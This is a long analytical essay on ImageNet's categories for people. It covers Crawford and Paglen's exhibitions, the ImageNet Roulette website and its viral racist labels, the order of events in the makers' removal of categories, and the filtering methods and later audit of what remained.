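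The photographs began with "apple", "apple tree" and "fruit", and went on to such categories as "debtor", "alcoholic" and "racist". The last group, "anomaly", included many people in masks and costumes. Paglen told Barry that everyone would agree about a picture of an apple, but that the categories became more abstract and more "relational" along the wall. The sequence illustrated the essay's fourth assumption. Paglen told Launay that at some point "a description of a person transforms into a judgement over ...", but each category was only a little less concrete than the one before, so it was hard to say where this happened.

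Hanging a category's pictures side by side also exposed faults that its name would not suggest. McKim found that "picker" combined people picking strawberries for fun, tea pickers in India and poor children searching through a rubbish dump. "Investor" and "entrepreneur" showed almost only white middle-aged men, while "convict" was much more diverse. Barry had the impression that nearly all the people under "drug addict" were Black or Latino and that nearly every "artist's model" was an Asian woman. These are critics' impressions of categories that Paglen selected, and neither critic gives figures, but they still suggest that a category with an inoffensive name, such as "investor", can contain a skewed set of pictures.

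The fashion house Prada held "Making Faces" on 19 and 20 January 2020 at Maxim's, a Paris restaurant dating from 1893, to coincide with the opening of the haute couture shows. The event was for members of Prada's travelling social club. Crawford and Paglen filled the rooms with pages from phrenology textbooks, old police photographs, modern training images and technology companies' patent applications. They hid phrenological busts and calipers among the restaurant's decorations. Paglen, in *Making Faces*, calls the installation a reminder of "the dark histories from which contemporary facial recognition systems emerge". He is claiming that facial recognition descends from these earlier practices, but placing a caliper near a patent application can only show that the two are alike.

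### From police files to training sets

Other evidence does connect face recognition with nineteenth-century police archives. Launay found Alphonse Bertillon's name in the bibliography of Bledsoe's 1963 report. Bertillon was a French police official who identified repeat offenders by their body measurements, a system that police forces widely adopted from the 1890s. Programmers later used police photographs in their work. In *They Took the Faces…*, a text about a print he made from one of these photographs, Paglen explains that the US standards institute supplied such pictures to face-recognition researchers around the world.

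Sekula's essay is the main link between this history and Crawford and Paglen's work. They took from it the scientist François Arago's 1839 remark that in photographs "objects preserve mathematically their forms". Sekula read this as a hope that a large enough archive of photographs would let the police measure criminals against everyone else. The hope failed because the photographs were too messy and too numerous to use without a system of clerks, statistics and index cards. Sekula therefore considered the filing cabinet more important than the camera. Crawford and Paglen's method follows the same reasoning, since two of its three layers concern the filing system rather than the pictures.

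Sekula also argued that portraits of criminals and portraits of respectable people belong to a single archive, because each group gets its meaning from comparison with the other. One of his examples is an 1846 book on the treatment of crime. Eliza Farnham, matron of the women's prison at Sing Sing in New York, added engravings of ten adult prisoners and eight children. The engravings were based on photographs by Mathew Brady, who spent most of those years photographing famous Americans. Farnham ended with three heads of people with "superior intellect" and asked readers to note the contrast.

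Farnham was a reformer who wanted to abolish the death penalty. Crawford and Paglen similarly note that many later criminologists who measured skulls were liberals and socialists hoping to make the courts fairer. Their good intentions did not make their measurements sound, and good intentions would not make a modern dataset sound either.

The archival tradition contains two projects, which the exhibitions tended to treat as one. *Facing Photographic Acts (After Allan Sekula)* (2025), an essay about teaching Sekula's text in Jerusalem, contrasts Bertillon with Francis Galton, the English statistician who founded eugenics. Bertillon's cards recorded a person's name and place of birth to establish who that person was. Galton layered the negatives of several portraits to produce an average face for a "type", such as the criminal, which erased the individuals.

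Face recognition in the strict sense continues Bertillon's project. It may be inaccurate or oppressive, but it doesn't depend on a belief that faces reveal character. ImageNet's categories for people are closer to Galton's project because they sort people into kinds, though they came from WordNet, not from Galton. Explaining how they came to be applied to photographs requires a history of ImageNet.

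### Archaeology and genealogy

Denton, Hanna and colleagues (2020), most of them at Google, began to write that history in *Bringing the People Back In*. They say that Crawford and Paglen's archaeology was a large part of their motivation. They call their method genealogy, a term from the philosopher Michel Foucault, by which they mean tracing how a practice came about and came to seem natural. They ask how the makers of benchmarks (the datasets on which researchers compare their programs) explain their decisions, what circumstances shaped the datasets, how the datasets became authoritative, and how people in the field collect and label data today.

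They ask this because people who build on a successful dataset stop noticing it and soon forget that it could have been different. Denton and colleagues also compare benchmarks to the fruit fly, which became a standard research animal in biology partly because it was cheap and easy to handle. Results from such a convenient stand-in may not hold for the more complicated thing it represents.

*Lines of Sight* (Hanna, Denton and colleagues, 2020), a popular account, applies this approach to ImageNet's origins. The name came from an earlier project to attach a single picture to each word in WordNet. The linguist Christiane Fellbaum told Fei-Fei Li, the future leader of the ImageNet team, that her group had found the task too large. Li took over the name in 2007 and aimed for many pictures per word. Senior colleagues advised against the project, and reviewers rejected her applications for federal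 funding. Li later described writing programs that got round websites' defences against bulk copying.

Inspecting the finished dataset would not reveal this history, which matters because it shows that ImageNet's scale was a choice and that experienced people opposed it. An editor choosing one picture by hand for "debtor" might have stopped to wonder what a debtor looks like, which a program downloading thousands of candidates could not do. But the history does not show that a different route would have led to better categories, since Fellbaum's plan would have started from the same dictionary.

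*On the Genealogy of Machine Learning Datasets* (Hanna, Amironesei and Nicole, 2021), the scholarly version of this excavation, examines the major texts about ImageNet's creation and influence. It identifies three themes in how computer vision researchers think about large datasets: more data is better, meaning is something to be computed, and some of the labour behind the data can stay out of sight. The London exhibition's wall of photographs and category names also gave visitors no sign of the low-paid workers who had sorted ImageNet's pictures, an omission that LensCulture's reviewer complained about. Barry puts their pay at about two dollars an hour. The essay does mention these workers.

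Crawford and Paglen's reading of the category "kleptomaniac" shows that balancing its images would not fix it, because photographs cannot show the trait. Counting the images could establish only how many there are and how many show women. Genealogy helps to explain how the category got into the dataset. The team valued quantity, set out to illustrate nearly every noun, and gave its workers no way to object to the word itself.

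Neither method can show how common a fault is or how it affects a trained program; researchers have to count and test to find that out. Genealogy also depends on written records, and Denton and colleagues acknowledge that the arguments and compromises behind a dataset often leave none, so they also proposed interviewing its makers and observing computer science laboratories at work.

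## What did ImageNet Roulette show, and did it change ImageNet?

Crawford and Paglen also trained a program only on ImageNet's categories for people, to see what it would do. In September 2019 they put it online as ImageNet Roulette, a website that labelled any picture a visitor uploaded. It spread quickly on Twitter, partly because many of the labels were funny and some were racist. Within days, ImageNet's makers announced that they would remove about 600,000 pictures of people, and several news outlets credited the art project. But the makers had begun their review a year earlier, so the website probably influenced only when and how widely people heard about it.

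### How the website worked

Leif Ryge, a Berlin developer working with Paglen's studio, wrote the software. He used Caffe, a free neural network toolkit from the University of California, Berkeley, and trained a model only on the pictures and labels in the person subtree. According to the ImageNet Roulette site, the project dropped proper nouns and every category with fewer than 100 pictures, which left over 2,500 labels. Barber (2019), in the Wired article *The Viral App That Labels You Isn't Quite What You Think*, gives 2,395 categories.

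The site handled each uploaded picture as follows:

1. A face detector, which is a separate program, looked for faces.
2. If it found any, it passed them to Ryge's model, which chose a category for each one.
3. The site returned the picture with a box around the face and the name of the category.
4. If the detector found no face, the model classified the whole scene, and the label appeared in the upper left corner.

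The BBC's *'Racist' AI art warns against bad training data* described the process differently, saying that the site found the stored photographs most similar to a selfie and returned their most popular tag. A trained classifier uses its weights to label an image and doesn't look up stored photographs.

The design of ImageNet Roulette affected its results. The model's only categories were kinds of people, and like other basic classifiers, it had to choose one even when none fitted. It therefore labelled even the pets that some visitors uploaded as kinds of people. The site also showed only the highest-scoring label, so visitors could not tell whether another label had scored almost as high.

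The model may also have been poorly prepared for selfies. According to the project's description, it was trained on ImageNet's photographs, in which the label often depends on an object such as a microphone or a glass of beer. But it usually had to classify a face alone. Unless Ryge also cropped the training pictures, which the description does not mention, much of what the model had learned would not have helped.

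The project published no accuracy figure, but accuracy was probably low. Yang and colleagues' classifier was often wrong with only 143 categories to choose from. Ryge's model had about seventeen times as many, some with as few as 100 pictures. It is also hard to say what a right answer would be for many categories, such as "nonsmoker" and "alliterator" (a speaker or writer who uses alliteration), which both appeared in the site's sample results.

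### What visitors got

*Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (Li, Kingsley and colleagues, 2023) dates the earliest tweet about the work to 12 March 2019, when it existed only as a physical exhibit. The public website followed in mid-September. Know Your Meme's *ImageNet Roulette* traces the site's spread from a woman's post on 15 September showing a label made up of words for a beautiful woman. Crawford tweeted about the site the next day. The New York Times, in an article reprinted as The New Daily's *‘Nerd’, ‘non-smoker’, ‘wrongdoer’* (2019), reported that the site was producing more than 100,000 labels an hour at one point that week. Crawford told the newspaper that the site's success was "a complete surprise".

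Some labels were apt. ImageNet Roulette labelled John F. Kennedy a politician and the broadcaster Diane Sawyer a newsreader, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Art Project Shows Racial Biases in Artificial Intelligence System*. These successes may mean little, because the training pictures probably included photographs of famous people. *ImageNet Roulette Highlights Bias in A.I. See For Yourself* (Newcomb, 2019) adds that the system labelled Boris Johnson, then the British prime minister, a "demagogue". Barber's results included "psycholinguist" and a synset for a person of no influence. One user got "Batman", which presumably meant an army officer's servant rather than the superhero, since the project had dropped proper nouns.

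The results for many Black users were much less amusing. Jamal Jordan, a journalist at the New York Times, reported that every photograph he uploaded came back with racial labels, including outdated words that are now offensive. Tabong Kima, a 24-year-old African American, tried the site because everyone on his Twitter feed seemed to be using it. It called him a "wrongdoer" and an "offender", and he wrote, "I don't think this is particularly funny." Hyperallergic's *600,000 Images Removed from AI Database After Art Project Exposes Racist Bias* describes Jordan's case and also reports the labels given to two candidates for the Democratic presidential nomination. The site wrongly labelled Andrew Yang, who is Asian American, a Buddhist, and it labelled Joe Biden a "grinner".

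Reporters noticed a racial pattern in these posts. In BuzzFeed News' *Here's How That Weird Face App Everyone Is Using Works*, Ryan Broderick found that he and his editor, both white, got labels unrelated to race, while the site classified many people of colour solely by ethnicity. NBC News similarly reported, and Smithsonian magazine repeated, that white users mostly got occupations or other roles, while darker-skinned users often got only a race.

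The site displayed a category's synonyms together, so a user could receive an offensive word merely because WordNet's editors had listed it beside "Black". The training pictures may also explain why the model chose racial categories so readily. If few dark-skinned people appear under "doctor" or "parent", a model will learn to treat dark skin as a sign of the categories where they do appear. Among 139 categories that Yang and colleagues considered both inoffensive and easy to picture, people with dark skin made up an average of only 6.2%. That fits the explanation, but nobody has published a test of it on Ryge's model.

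### What the labels can prove

ImageNet Roulette was good evidence of what ImageNet's categories can produce. People could already predict from the category names that a classifier trained on them would be able to insult people, but the website showed that one did so for ordinary selfies. An engineer needed only free software and a copy of the dataset to build it, and Ryge did not have to write any of the offensive labels. Crawford and Paglen's essay could describe a stranger labeled "kleptomaniac", but the site also let people experience being labeled themselves, as Kima did when he saw an accusation printed beside his own face.

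It is much weaker evidence of how often this happened. The site warned that it "regularly" returned racist and misogynistic results but gave no numbers. The public record consists mostly of what users chose to post. Li and colleagues searched Twitter for mentions of the project and used software to filter out irrelevant posts, which left 2,813 tweets from 2,286 people. The software classified about 1,475 of these (52%) as sharing evidence, typically a picture of the result. The site produced more labels than that in one minute at its busiest.

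The posts are also unlikely to be typical, because people had more reason to share a ridiculous or insulting label than one like "computer user". Journalists then often chose the same posts, so the number of articles exaggerates the number of cases. Kima's case and the picture of Yang and Biden each appear in more than one article. Ruiz (2019), in *Leading online database to remove 600,000 images*, quotes a Black user whose list of labels matches Jordan's word for word, so this is probably the same post.

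The word "offender" in Kima's label repeats a familiar stereotype about young Black men, and the model may have responded to his skin colour. Broderick, who is white and has never been convicted of a crime, got "first offender", a category in the same branch. Without knowing how many Black and white visitors received such labels, we cannot say whether the model gave them to Black people more often.

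A person's label could also depend on trivial details. *How AI Selfie App ImageNet Roulette Took the Internet by Storm* (Gat, 2019) describes an artist whose first photograph was labelled with several words for a dull, bookish person. When he took off his glasses, the site labelled him a rape suspect. When he rearranged his hair and smiled, it labelled him a first offender. He was the same man each time, so at most one of these judgements could have reflected anything lasting about him. This instability makes the site a good demonstration that the classification was worthless, but a poor way to measure bias from one picture per person.

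Jordan's case is stronger because he uploaded several photographs and got racial labels each time, while other people's labels changed depending on their glasses. Selection can explain why we heard about Jordan, but not why his results were so consistent. His experience and the pattern reporters noticed make it likely that the model associated dark skin with racial categories, but they don't show how large the difference between groups was.

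Measuring that difference would have required a fixed set of photographs, taken in similar conditions, of people who had stated their own ethnicity. A researcher could then have counted how many people in each group got a racial label, a criminal label or an occupation. Li and colleagues describe a case that came closer to this, in 2020, when Twitter users suspected that the site's cropping software preferred white faces. They posted tall images with Barack Obama at one end and the white senator Mitch McConnell at the other, swapped the positions, and checked which face the software kept. Researchers later measured the effect statistically. Visitors to ImageNet Roulette mostly uploaded photographs of themselves, so their results were hard to compare, and the website closed about two weeks after its launch.

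Crawford and Paglen called the site a provocation and did not present it as a measurement. But Paglen, in *ImageNet Roulette*, also writes that it "lets the training set 'speak for itself'", which leaves out his and Ryge's role. A model trained on the same pictures would have insulted fewer people if it had an "other" category or gave no answer when its probabilities were low. A Twitter user quoted by Li and colleagues described the project better, as an exaggeration of a real problem for effect.

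Some journalists blurred this distinction further. Ruiz wrote that "ImageNet technology" had classified the users' selfies, as if ImageNet were a program already in use, but Ryge's program had classified them. Hyperallergic blamed the bias on the prejudices of the Mechanical Turk workers, who had not chosen the offensive names.

### The objection that hardly anyone used these categories

ImageNet's makers told Barber that researchers rarely used the pictures of people. Researchers usually worked with the smaller ImageNet-1K, and Barber adds that the best models trained on it are typically the ones used in other research and products. On this view, ImageNet Roulette revealed a fault in a part of the dataset that had little influence on real systems.

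Crawford largely agreed about the facts, writing in a tweet quoted by BuzzFeed News that the person category was "rarely used or talked about". ImageNet Roulette is not evidence against this, because Ryge trained a new model for the project instead of testing one that a company or police force was using. Several articles nevertheless went straight from discussing the selfies to discussing the spread of facial recognition in policing. Ruiz, for example, called the implications "far-reaching" because law enforcement agencies, employers and schools increasingly used facial recognition. That was a reason for concern about the technology, but the labels visitors received do not show that any of these organizations relied on the person subtree.

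Paglen replied to Barber that the data had apparently gone unexamined for ten years, and that the people who built such datasets seemed to have "had no idea what's in them". He was accusing the makers of carelessness, while they were denying that the categories had done much damage, so both can be right. He exaggerated slightly, given the team's filter of 2009 and its review from 2018. But in that review the team judged more than half of the categories for people unsafe, which supports his main point.

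Alexander Wong, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo who had studied bias in ImageNet, gave Barber a more sympathetic explanation for the delay. In 2009, researchers were still struggling to get programs to recognise objects at all, and the success of deep learning surprised them. He also thought the bias in widely used models was more likely to come from people who appear incidentally in pictures of other things, such as basketballs and computers.

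### The order of events

Whether the project changed ImageNet depends largely on the dates. Yang and colleagues, who provide the dates given by ImageNet's makers, announced the removal plan in a September 2019 post.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 September 2018 | ImageNet's makers begin a project to review the person subtree |
| January 2019 | They disable downloads of everything except ImageNet-1K |
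| March 2019 | A physical version of ImageNet Roulette goes on show |
| August 2019 | The makers submit their paper for peer review |
| 12 September 2019 | "Training Humans" opens in Milan, and the public website follows within days |
| 17 September 2019 | The makers announce that they will remove 1,593 categories and 600,040 pictures |
| 18 September 2019 | Tweets about ImageNet Roulette reach their peak of 617 in a day |
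| 27 September 2019 | Crawford and Paglen take the website offline |
| 30 January 2020 | The makers present their paper at a conference in Barcelona |
| 11 March 2021 | They post the cleaned dataset |

ImageNet's makers had an interest in showing that they acted first, but other people can confirm part of their account. Crawford and Paglen's essay confirms the January date. They noticed that the pictures of people had stopped loading and that ImageNet's website displayed a maintenance notice. Chris Dulhanty, one of Wong's graduate students, asked the ImageNet team for the data earlier that year and got no answer. He assumed that the ageing website had technical problems.

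The start date of September 2018 comes only from the makers themselves, but the contents of their post make an early start very likely. The post reported imageability ratings for 2,394 categories and annotations of skin colour, gender and age for 13,900 pictures. That was too much work to design, carry out and analyse in the five days between the Milan exhibition's opening and the post.

In an update of 13 October 2019, the team said it planned to release its first changes by the end of the year. In February 2020, Princeton's news office still expected a new version "soon". In March 2021, almost eighteen months after the original announcement, ImageNet (2021) reported that the full dataset was available again without 2,702 of its categories for people. The 1,000 categories used in the competition did not change.

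### Who got the credit

Most headlines linked the removal of the images to the art project. The headline on Ruiz's article in The Art Newspaper said that the database would remove them "after art project reveals its racist bias", and Hyperallergic's was similar. "After" is accurate about the timing of the announcement, but most readers will take it to mean "because". Ruiz was more careful in the text, noting that the makers' post appeared five days after the exhibition opened and didn't mention the art project.

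Others said outright that ImageNet Roulette caused the removal. *Viral AI selfie app gets thousands of racist images pulled from internet* (Yalcinkaya, 2019) credits the app in its headline and describes the removal as already done. Smithsonian magazine called the announcement a "reversal", although the ImageNet team was continuing a review it had begun the year before. The story then appeared in academic writing. *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* (2020) dates the disappearance of the person category to a week after the project's launch, about eight months after it actually happened. Li and colleagues, who study how public pressure changes algorithms, also describe the removal as a result of the project and the attention it received.

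ImageNet's makers rejected this version. The opening of their post describes the work as "initiated, conceptualized, and executed solely by the above authors", and their paper repeats the claim in its acknowledgements. Researchers seldom need to say this about their own work, so the wording looks like a response to the headlines. The opening also mentions the paper's publication in 2020, so the team revised it at some point and may have added the sentence after 17 September.

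The two groups were connected, however. In their essay, Crawford and Paglen thank Olga Russakovsky, one of the five researchers behind the ImageNet review, among people who gave editorial feedback, technical support or other help. They also thank Arvind Narayanan, whom Yang and colleagues thank for "thoughtful discussions" in their own paper. The acknowledgements don't show when these conversations took place or who influenced whom. They are compatible with the makers' claim about who started and carried out the review, but they make it unlikely that the two projects developed in complete ignorance of each other.

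Crawford and Paglen did not claim to have caused the removal. In their closing notice on the website, they wrote that the project had "achieved its aims" and that they welcomed the makers' "recognition of the problem". But the notice encouraged the misunderstanding, because they also wrote that the makers would act "after ten years of leaving ImageNet as it was". By then the makers had publicly described a year of work, and Crawford and Paglen knew that the pictures had disappeared in January.

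The headlines also credited them with the removal, which they had not asked for. They argue in their essay that deleting offensive terms is not an easy fix, and warn that when datasets disappear, researchers can no longer trace how their labels passed into other systems. Paglen told Barber that copies were probably still on servers and home computers, so the removal mainly made the bias harder to study. He also objected that a large part of "a historically important database" had vanished without anybody saying anything. The website achieved a different aim, which was to get people talking about training data.

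### What the publicity changed

The website cannot have prompted the makers to begin their review or disable the downloads, because both came before even the physical exhibit of March 2019. Crawford and Paglen began their two years of research before the review, so they could have influenced the makers earlier, in private. But neither side has described any such influence, and the shared acknowledgements are too vague to establish it.

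The makers published their summary on 17 September, while selfies from ImageNet Roulette were filling Twitter and reporters were starting to write about them. The makers' paper was still under review and they had not yet released it, so they had no obvious scientific reason to publish a summary then. When BuzzFeed News asked for a comment, the team's spokesperson referred to the summary. The simplest explanation is that the makers brought forward a planned announcement to answer the publicity, but they have not said so, and the date could be a coincidence.

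There is little sign that publicity changed the substance of the plan. The makers eventually removed 2,702 categories instead of the 1,593 they had first announced because they also removed categories that were hard to picture, as the September post had already proposed. Public attention did not produce a quick release either.

ImageNet Roulette's clearest effect was on public knowledge. Princeton's own account, *Researchers devise approach to reduce biases in computer vision data sets* (Sharlach, 2020), acknowledges that the art project "brought increased attention to these concerns". The makers' paper would have reached specialists anyway, but without the website the BBC and the New York Times probably would not have explained to their audiences where an image dataset gets its labels. Even within the field, news of the review had not spread well. Dulhanty, who was himself studying bias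 in ImageNet, had not known that the missing pictures were connected to the review.

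## What did ImageNet's makers remove, and what stayed?

ImageNet's makers removed 2,674 of the 2,832 categories for people, along with just over a million pictures. They first took out words that might offend someone, then words that are hard to picture. The version they released in March 2021 keeps 158 categories for people, with 133,697 pictures. Most of the models that outsiders have since checked were trained on the old version.

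### Sorting words into safe and unsafe

Yang and colleagues gave the first round to 12 graduate students in their own department, men and women from four countries. Each student received a spreadsheet of category names with their definitions and typed a number beside each one:

- **0, offensive:** the word is offensive in itself, like a racial slur or a profanity.
- **1, sensitive:** the word is not offensive in itself but could offend if someone applies it wrongly. The instructions gave "Russian", "Christian", "Republican", "Woman" and "thief" as examples.
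- **2, safe:** neither of these.

The instructions favoured removal. The column was pre-filled with zeros, so a category was kept only if a student changed its number. Students who were unsure had to choose "sensitive" or "offensive", because the team wanted no mistakes in the safe list. For words that sounded negative, students had to consider whether they would mind being called that themselves. They also had to read the definitions. "Lightweight", for example, is unsafe when it means a person of little significance but safe when it means a wrestler in a certain weight class.

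The students marked 1,593 categories unsafe. According to Ruiz, 438 were offensive and 1,155 were sensitive, so nearly three-quarters, including "theist" and "separatist", were not offensive in themselves. The first round mostly removed ordinary descriptions of people's religion, origins, politics and circumstances, although news coverage concentrated on slurs.

This caution is easy to defend for labels that a program will attach to strangers, because a bad category can insult somebody and a researcher loses little when one is missing. But the students applied the rule unevenly. The instructions listed "Woman" as sensitive because it classifies people by sex, yet "daughter", "sister" and "mother" passed as safe, even though they classify people by both sex and family.

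Twelve students from one department are also a small panel for judging what offends people. Yang and colleagues cite a study of swearing by the linguist Kristy Beers Fägersten, who found that ratings of offensiveness depended heavily on the surrounding dialogue and on the rater's gender and race. They don't report how often the twelve students agreed with each other. But they called the other 1,239 categories only "temporarily" safe and planned to let visitors to the ImageNet website report more unsafe ones.

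The students judged the words without looking at the pictures. They were instructed to assume that a program could predict every label from an image, however unlikely that was. A "safe" category is therefore one whose name is inoffensive. Yang and colleagues stress that an inoffensive name doesn't make it possible, useful or ethical to infer the label from someone's appearance. In their September 2019 post, they suggest that one justified use might be identifying swimmers to keep them safe.

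### Rating how easily a word calls up a picture

The second round dealt with words like "philanthropist", which are inoffensive but can't be shown in a photograph. Yang and colleagues borrowed a measure from psychology called imageability, "the ease with which the word arouses imagery". Workers on Mechanical Turk saw each category's synonyms and definition and rated how easily they could form a mental image of it, from 1 (very hard) to 5 (very easy). The instructions gave "ballet dancer" and "swimmer" as examples of a 5 and "liar" and "atheist" as examples of a 1. "Professor" fell in between, because professors may share some features but can also look very different.

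To catch careless workers, the team used 20 categories with obvious answers. It expected a 5 for ten of them, including "nurse" and "skier", and a 1 for the other ten, including "theist" and "Utopian". It then calculated how far each worker's answers were from the expected ones:

error = √(average of (worker's rating − expected rating)²)

The team discarded all the ratings of any worker whose error was 2.0 or more, which excluded people who were not paying attention while allowing honest disagreement. Someone who always clicked 3 would be wrong by 2 on every question, for an error of exactly 2.0, and would fail. Someone who always clicked 5 would be right on half the questions and wrong by 4 on the rest, for an error of about 2.8. But a worker who rated the easy words 4 and the hard words 2 would have an error of only 1.0 and pass.

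The number of ratings varied from word to word. Once a category had at least four, the program set aside the latest three and calculated the mean (μ) and the standard deviation (σ, a measure of spread) of the earlier ones. It stopped collecting if each of the latest three met this condition:

μ − σ ≤ rating ≤ μ + σ

Suppose the first two workers answer 1 and 3, which gives a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. If the next three answers all lie between 1 and 3, the program stops and averages all five. If one of them is a 5, it collects another rating and checks again. Categories needed 8.8 ratings on average.

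The median score was 2.60, and only 158 of the 1,239 safe categories scored 4 or more, the threshold the team chose after looking through the results. "Rock star" (4.86), "skier" (4.50) and "cashier" (4.20) passed, while "bookworm" (3.77), "job candidate" (2.64) and "hobbyist" (1.20) failed.

Some words got oddly high scores. "Daughter" got a perfect 5.0 and "sister" got 4.6, although a photograph of a woman doesn't show whether she has siblings. Yang and colleagues suggest that workers who had a daughter or a sister pictured her. The workers were asked whether a word brings a picture to mind. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that for computer vision it matters more whether a picture can show that the word applies, but they chose the first question because psychologists had well-tested methods for asking it.

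Unfamiliar words also scored low. "Cotter", meaning a peasant in the Scottish Highlands, scored 1.70, while "peasant" scored 3.36. The team was not very concerned about this, since workers are more likely to mislabel pictures when they don't know the word.

A more serious weakness of the method is that a stereotype makes a word easy to picture. "Bridegroom" also scored 5.0, and Yang and colleagues describe the imagery it evokes as "highly culturally-biased". A worker who immediately imagines a man in a dark suit will rate the word as very easy to picture, though many bridegrooms wear something else. The threshold may therefore have favoured some of the categories that people have the most fixed ideas about.

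Yang and colleagues had doubts about several of the categories they kept. They asked whether "Queen of England" was an acceptable category for visual recognition, and whether "basketball player" would be better as "person interacting with a basketball", which describes what a camera can record and makes no claim about who the person is.

The two rounds filtered for different things. The September 2019 post gives imageability ratings for 2,394 categories, all except the 438 offensive ones, and 219 of them scored above 4. At most 158 of those can have been safe. If the ratings did not change before the paper appeared, at least 61 of the sensitive categories were easy to picture, and the second round alone would have kept them.

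### What a classifier learned from the rejected categories

Yang and colleagues then tested whether words that people find hard to picture are also hard for a classifier to recognise. They reasoned that if the pictures under a word like "hobbyist" had little in common, a classifier should do badly. But if search engines had filled the category with simplified, stereotyped pictures, it might do well. That would be more worrying, because the classifier would be learning the stereotype and could repeat it.

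For this test they used their classifier of 143 safe categories, a standard 34-layer network called ResNet34. Its accuracy was 63.8% on the categories that scored 4 or more for imageability and 53.0% on the others. Across all 143 categories, the correlation between imageability and accuracy was r = 0.23, which means that differences in imageability account for only about 5% of the variation in accuracy (r² ≈ 0.05). If the two were unrelated, a correlation this strong would turn up by chance less than once in 200 tries (p = 0.0048).

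On average, the program also did somewhat better on the words that people could picture. But the 53.0% accuracy matters more than the gap, because random guessing among 143 names would be right only 0.7% of the time. The program found dependable patterns in the pictures even for categories that the workers found very hard to picture. The extreme case is "ancient", where it succeeded thanks to pictures of artefacts.

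The experiment doesn't show how many of those patterns were stereotypes. Some low-scoring words have fair visual clues. "Folk dancer" scored below 4, although folk dancers often wear recognisable clothes. Yang and colleagues examined only four categories closely and left the rest to later research. Low accuracy also doesn't prove that a word is hard to picture. The classifier was only 40% accurate on "bridegroom", despite the word's perfect imageability score, mainly because it confused the category with the other one of that name.

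### Who appears in the pictures

Neither round addressed who appears in the pictures under an acceptable name. To study this, Yang and colleagues went through eleven characteristics that US anti-discrimination laws protect and judged that only skin colour, gender and age might be visible in a photograph. They took the 139 safe and imageable categories that had at least 100 pictures and drew 100 pictures at random from each, 13,900 in all.

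Mechanical Turk workers first picked out the people in each picture who looked like members of the category. They then recorded each person's apparent gender (male, female or unsure), skin colour (light, medium or dark) and age group. The team had tried face detectors for the first step but rejected them, because a detector that misses some groups would have distorted the count. At least two workers had to agree on every entry, and the record drew on 109,545 individual judgements.

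The workers found fewer women than men overall, and few people with dark skin. The categories with the most dark-skinned people tended to match stereotypes. Workers marked 66.4% of the pictures of "rapper" and 34.5% of those of "basketball player" as showing dark skin. "First lady" reached 51.9%, but that was because most of its pictures show Michelle Obama, who was First Lady of the United States while the team was building ImageNet.

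Publishing these records would have let researchers test whether their programs make more mistakes on some groups than on others. Yang and colleagues decided against it, because a wrong guess about someone's gender, colour or age could distress the person in the photograph. They instead proposed a web tool that would keep the records private and give out balanced sets of pictures.

The tool would balance a category by leaving pictures out. If a category had 90 pictures of men and 10 of women, and a user asked for equal numbers, the tool would keep nine women (90% of the smaller group) and nine men, and return 18 pictures. It would drop the tenth woman because, if it kept all the women, anyone comparing the balanced set with the original could work out that the workers had marked every missing person as male. For the same reason, the tool would not return only one group or use a group with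 fewer than ten pictures.

Yang and colleagues calculated that they could balance 131 of the 139 categories by gender, 117 by skin colour and 81 by age, but only one characteristic at a time, because balancing two would leave too few pictures. In the example, balancing even one removes more than four-fifths of the category's pictures and adds no new photographs of women.

The team seems never to have released the tool. The September 2019 post described it as under construction, and the March 2021 announcement of the cleaned dataset does not mention it. In August 2026 the project's web page offered the paper, a citation and a link to the post, but not the tool.

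### Conflicting figures

Published accounts disagree about how much the team removed. The numbers of pictures in Yang and colleagues' paper fit together as follows:

| | Categories for people | Pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Person subtree in the 2011 version | 2,832 | 1,177,284 |
| Removed as unsafe | 1,593 | 600,040 |
| Removed as hard to picture | 1,081 | 443,547 |
| Kept in the 2021 version | 158 | 133,697 |

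The two rounds together removed 2,674 categories. ImageNet's makers reported 2,702 in their March 2021 announcement, and nobody has explained the difference of 28. The released files match the lower number. Hugging Face, a company that hosts datasets and models, has a copy of the 2021 version with 19,167 categories, 2,674 fewer than the original 21,841.

Sources also differ on the number of pictures of people, giving either 1.2 million or 1.5 million. The first figure is rounded from the 1,177,284 in the table. The second comes from Crawford and Paglen's closing notice for ImageNet Roulette. Ruiz quotes them as writing that ImageNet's team would remove "half of the 1.5 million images" of people. The larger figure is probably a mistake, because the 600,040 pictures due for removal at the time were about half of 1.2 million but 40% of 1.5 million.

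Most headlines gave the number of removed pictures as 600,000, which turned out to be too low because it covers only the unsafe categories, such as slurs. Yang and colleagues recommended deleting those categories entirely, but asked researchers only to avoid training on words that are hard to picture, such as "epidemiologist" and "vegetarian." Both groups were deleted in the 2021 version of ImageNet, which brought the total to 1,043,587 pictures, or 89% of those in the person subtree.

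### The 158 categories that stayed

In *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, Luccioni and Crawford (2024) examined what remained after the clean-up. Sasha Luccioni works at Hugging Face, and Crawford was already one of ImageNet's best-known critics. Even so, they call the makers' removal of the worst categories an important step, and much of their audit consists of counts that others can repeat.

The total number of pictures fell from 14,197,087 to 13,153,500. (The first figure is 35 lower than the makers' own, for no stated reason.) The difference of 1,043,587 is exactly the number of pictures in the deleted categories, so the team apparently removed whole categories and left the others unchanged. In October 2019 it had said that it was also dealing with "potentially questionable photos", but that work isn't reflected in these totals.

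That helps to explain what Luccioni and Crawford found in the pictures. "Model" consists almost entirely of sexualised pictures of women, many of them pornographic. "Sleeper" contains photographs of people asleep on trains, in parks and in bed, taken without their knowledge. "Birth", which is meant for newborn babies, includes a close-up of a woman giving birth.

The 12 students judged only whether words were offensive. Luccioni and Crawford mistakenly write that they judged images, which makes the review look careless when its fault was its narrow scope. "Sleeper" is a harmless word, and a student who saw only the word and its definition had no reason to mark it offensive. Mechanical Turk workers did later see a sample of the pictures, but their job was to record the skin colour and age of the people in them, not to report unsuitable photographs.

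The audit found problems with the remaining names as well:

- **Overlap:** "Professor" and "assistant professor" are separate categories, and so are "tennis player" and "tennis pro".
- **Repetition:** "Captain" appears twice, once for the pilot of an airship and once for an army rank. "Runner" also appears twice, for anyone who travels on foot by running and for a trained athlete.
- **Relationships:** Nobody is simply a "friend" or a "stranger". People are friends of someone or strangers to someone, and the other person may not be in the picture.
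- **Changing facts:** "President" and "ex-president" are both categories, and every president shown is American. George W. Bush has moved from one category to the other, but his photographs have not.

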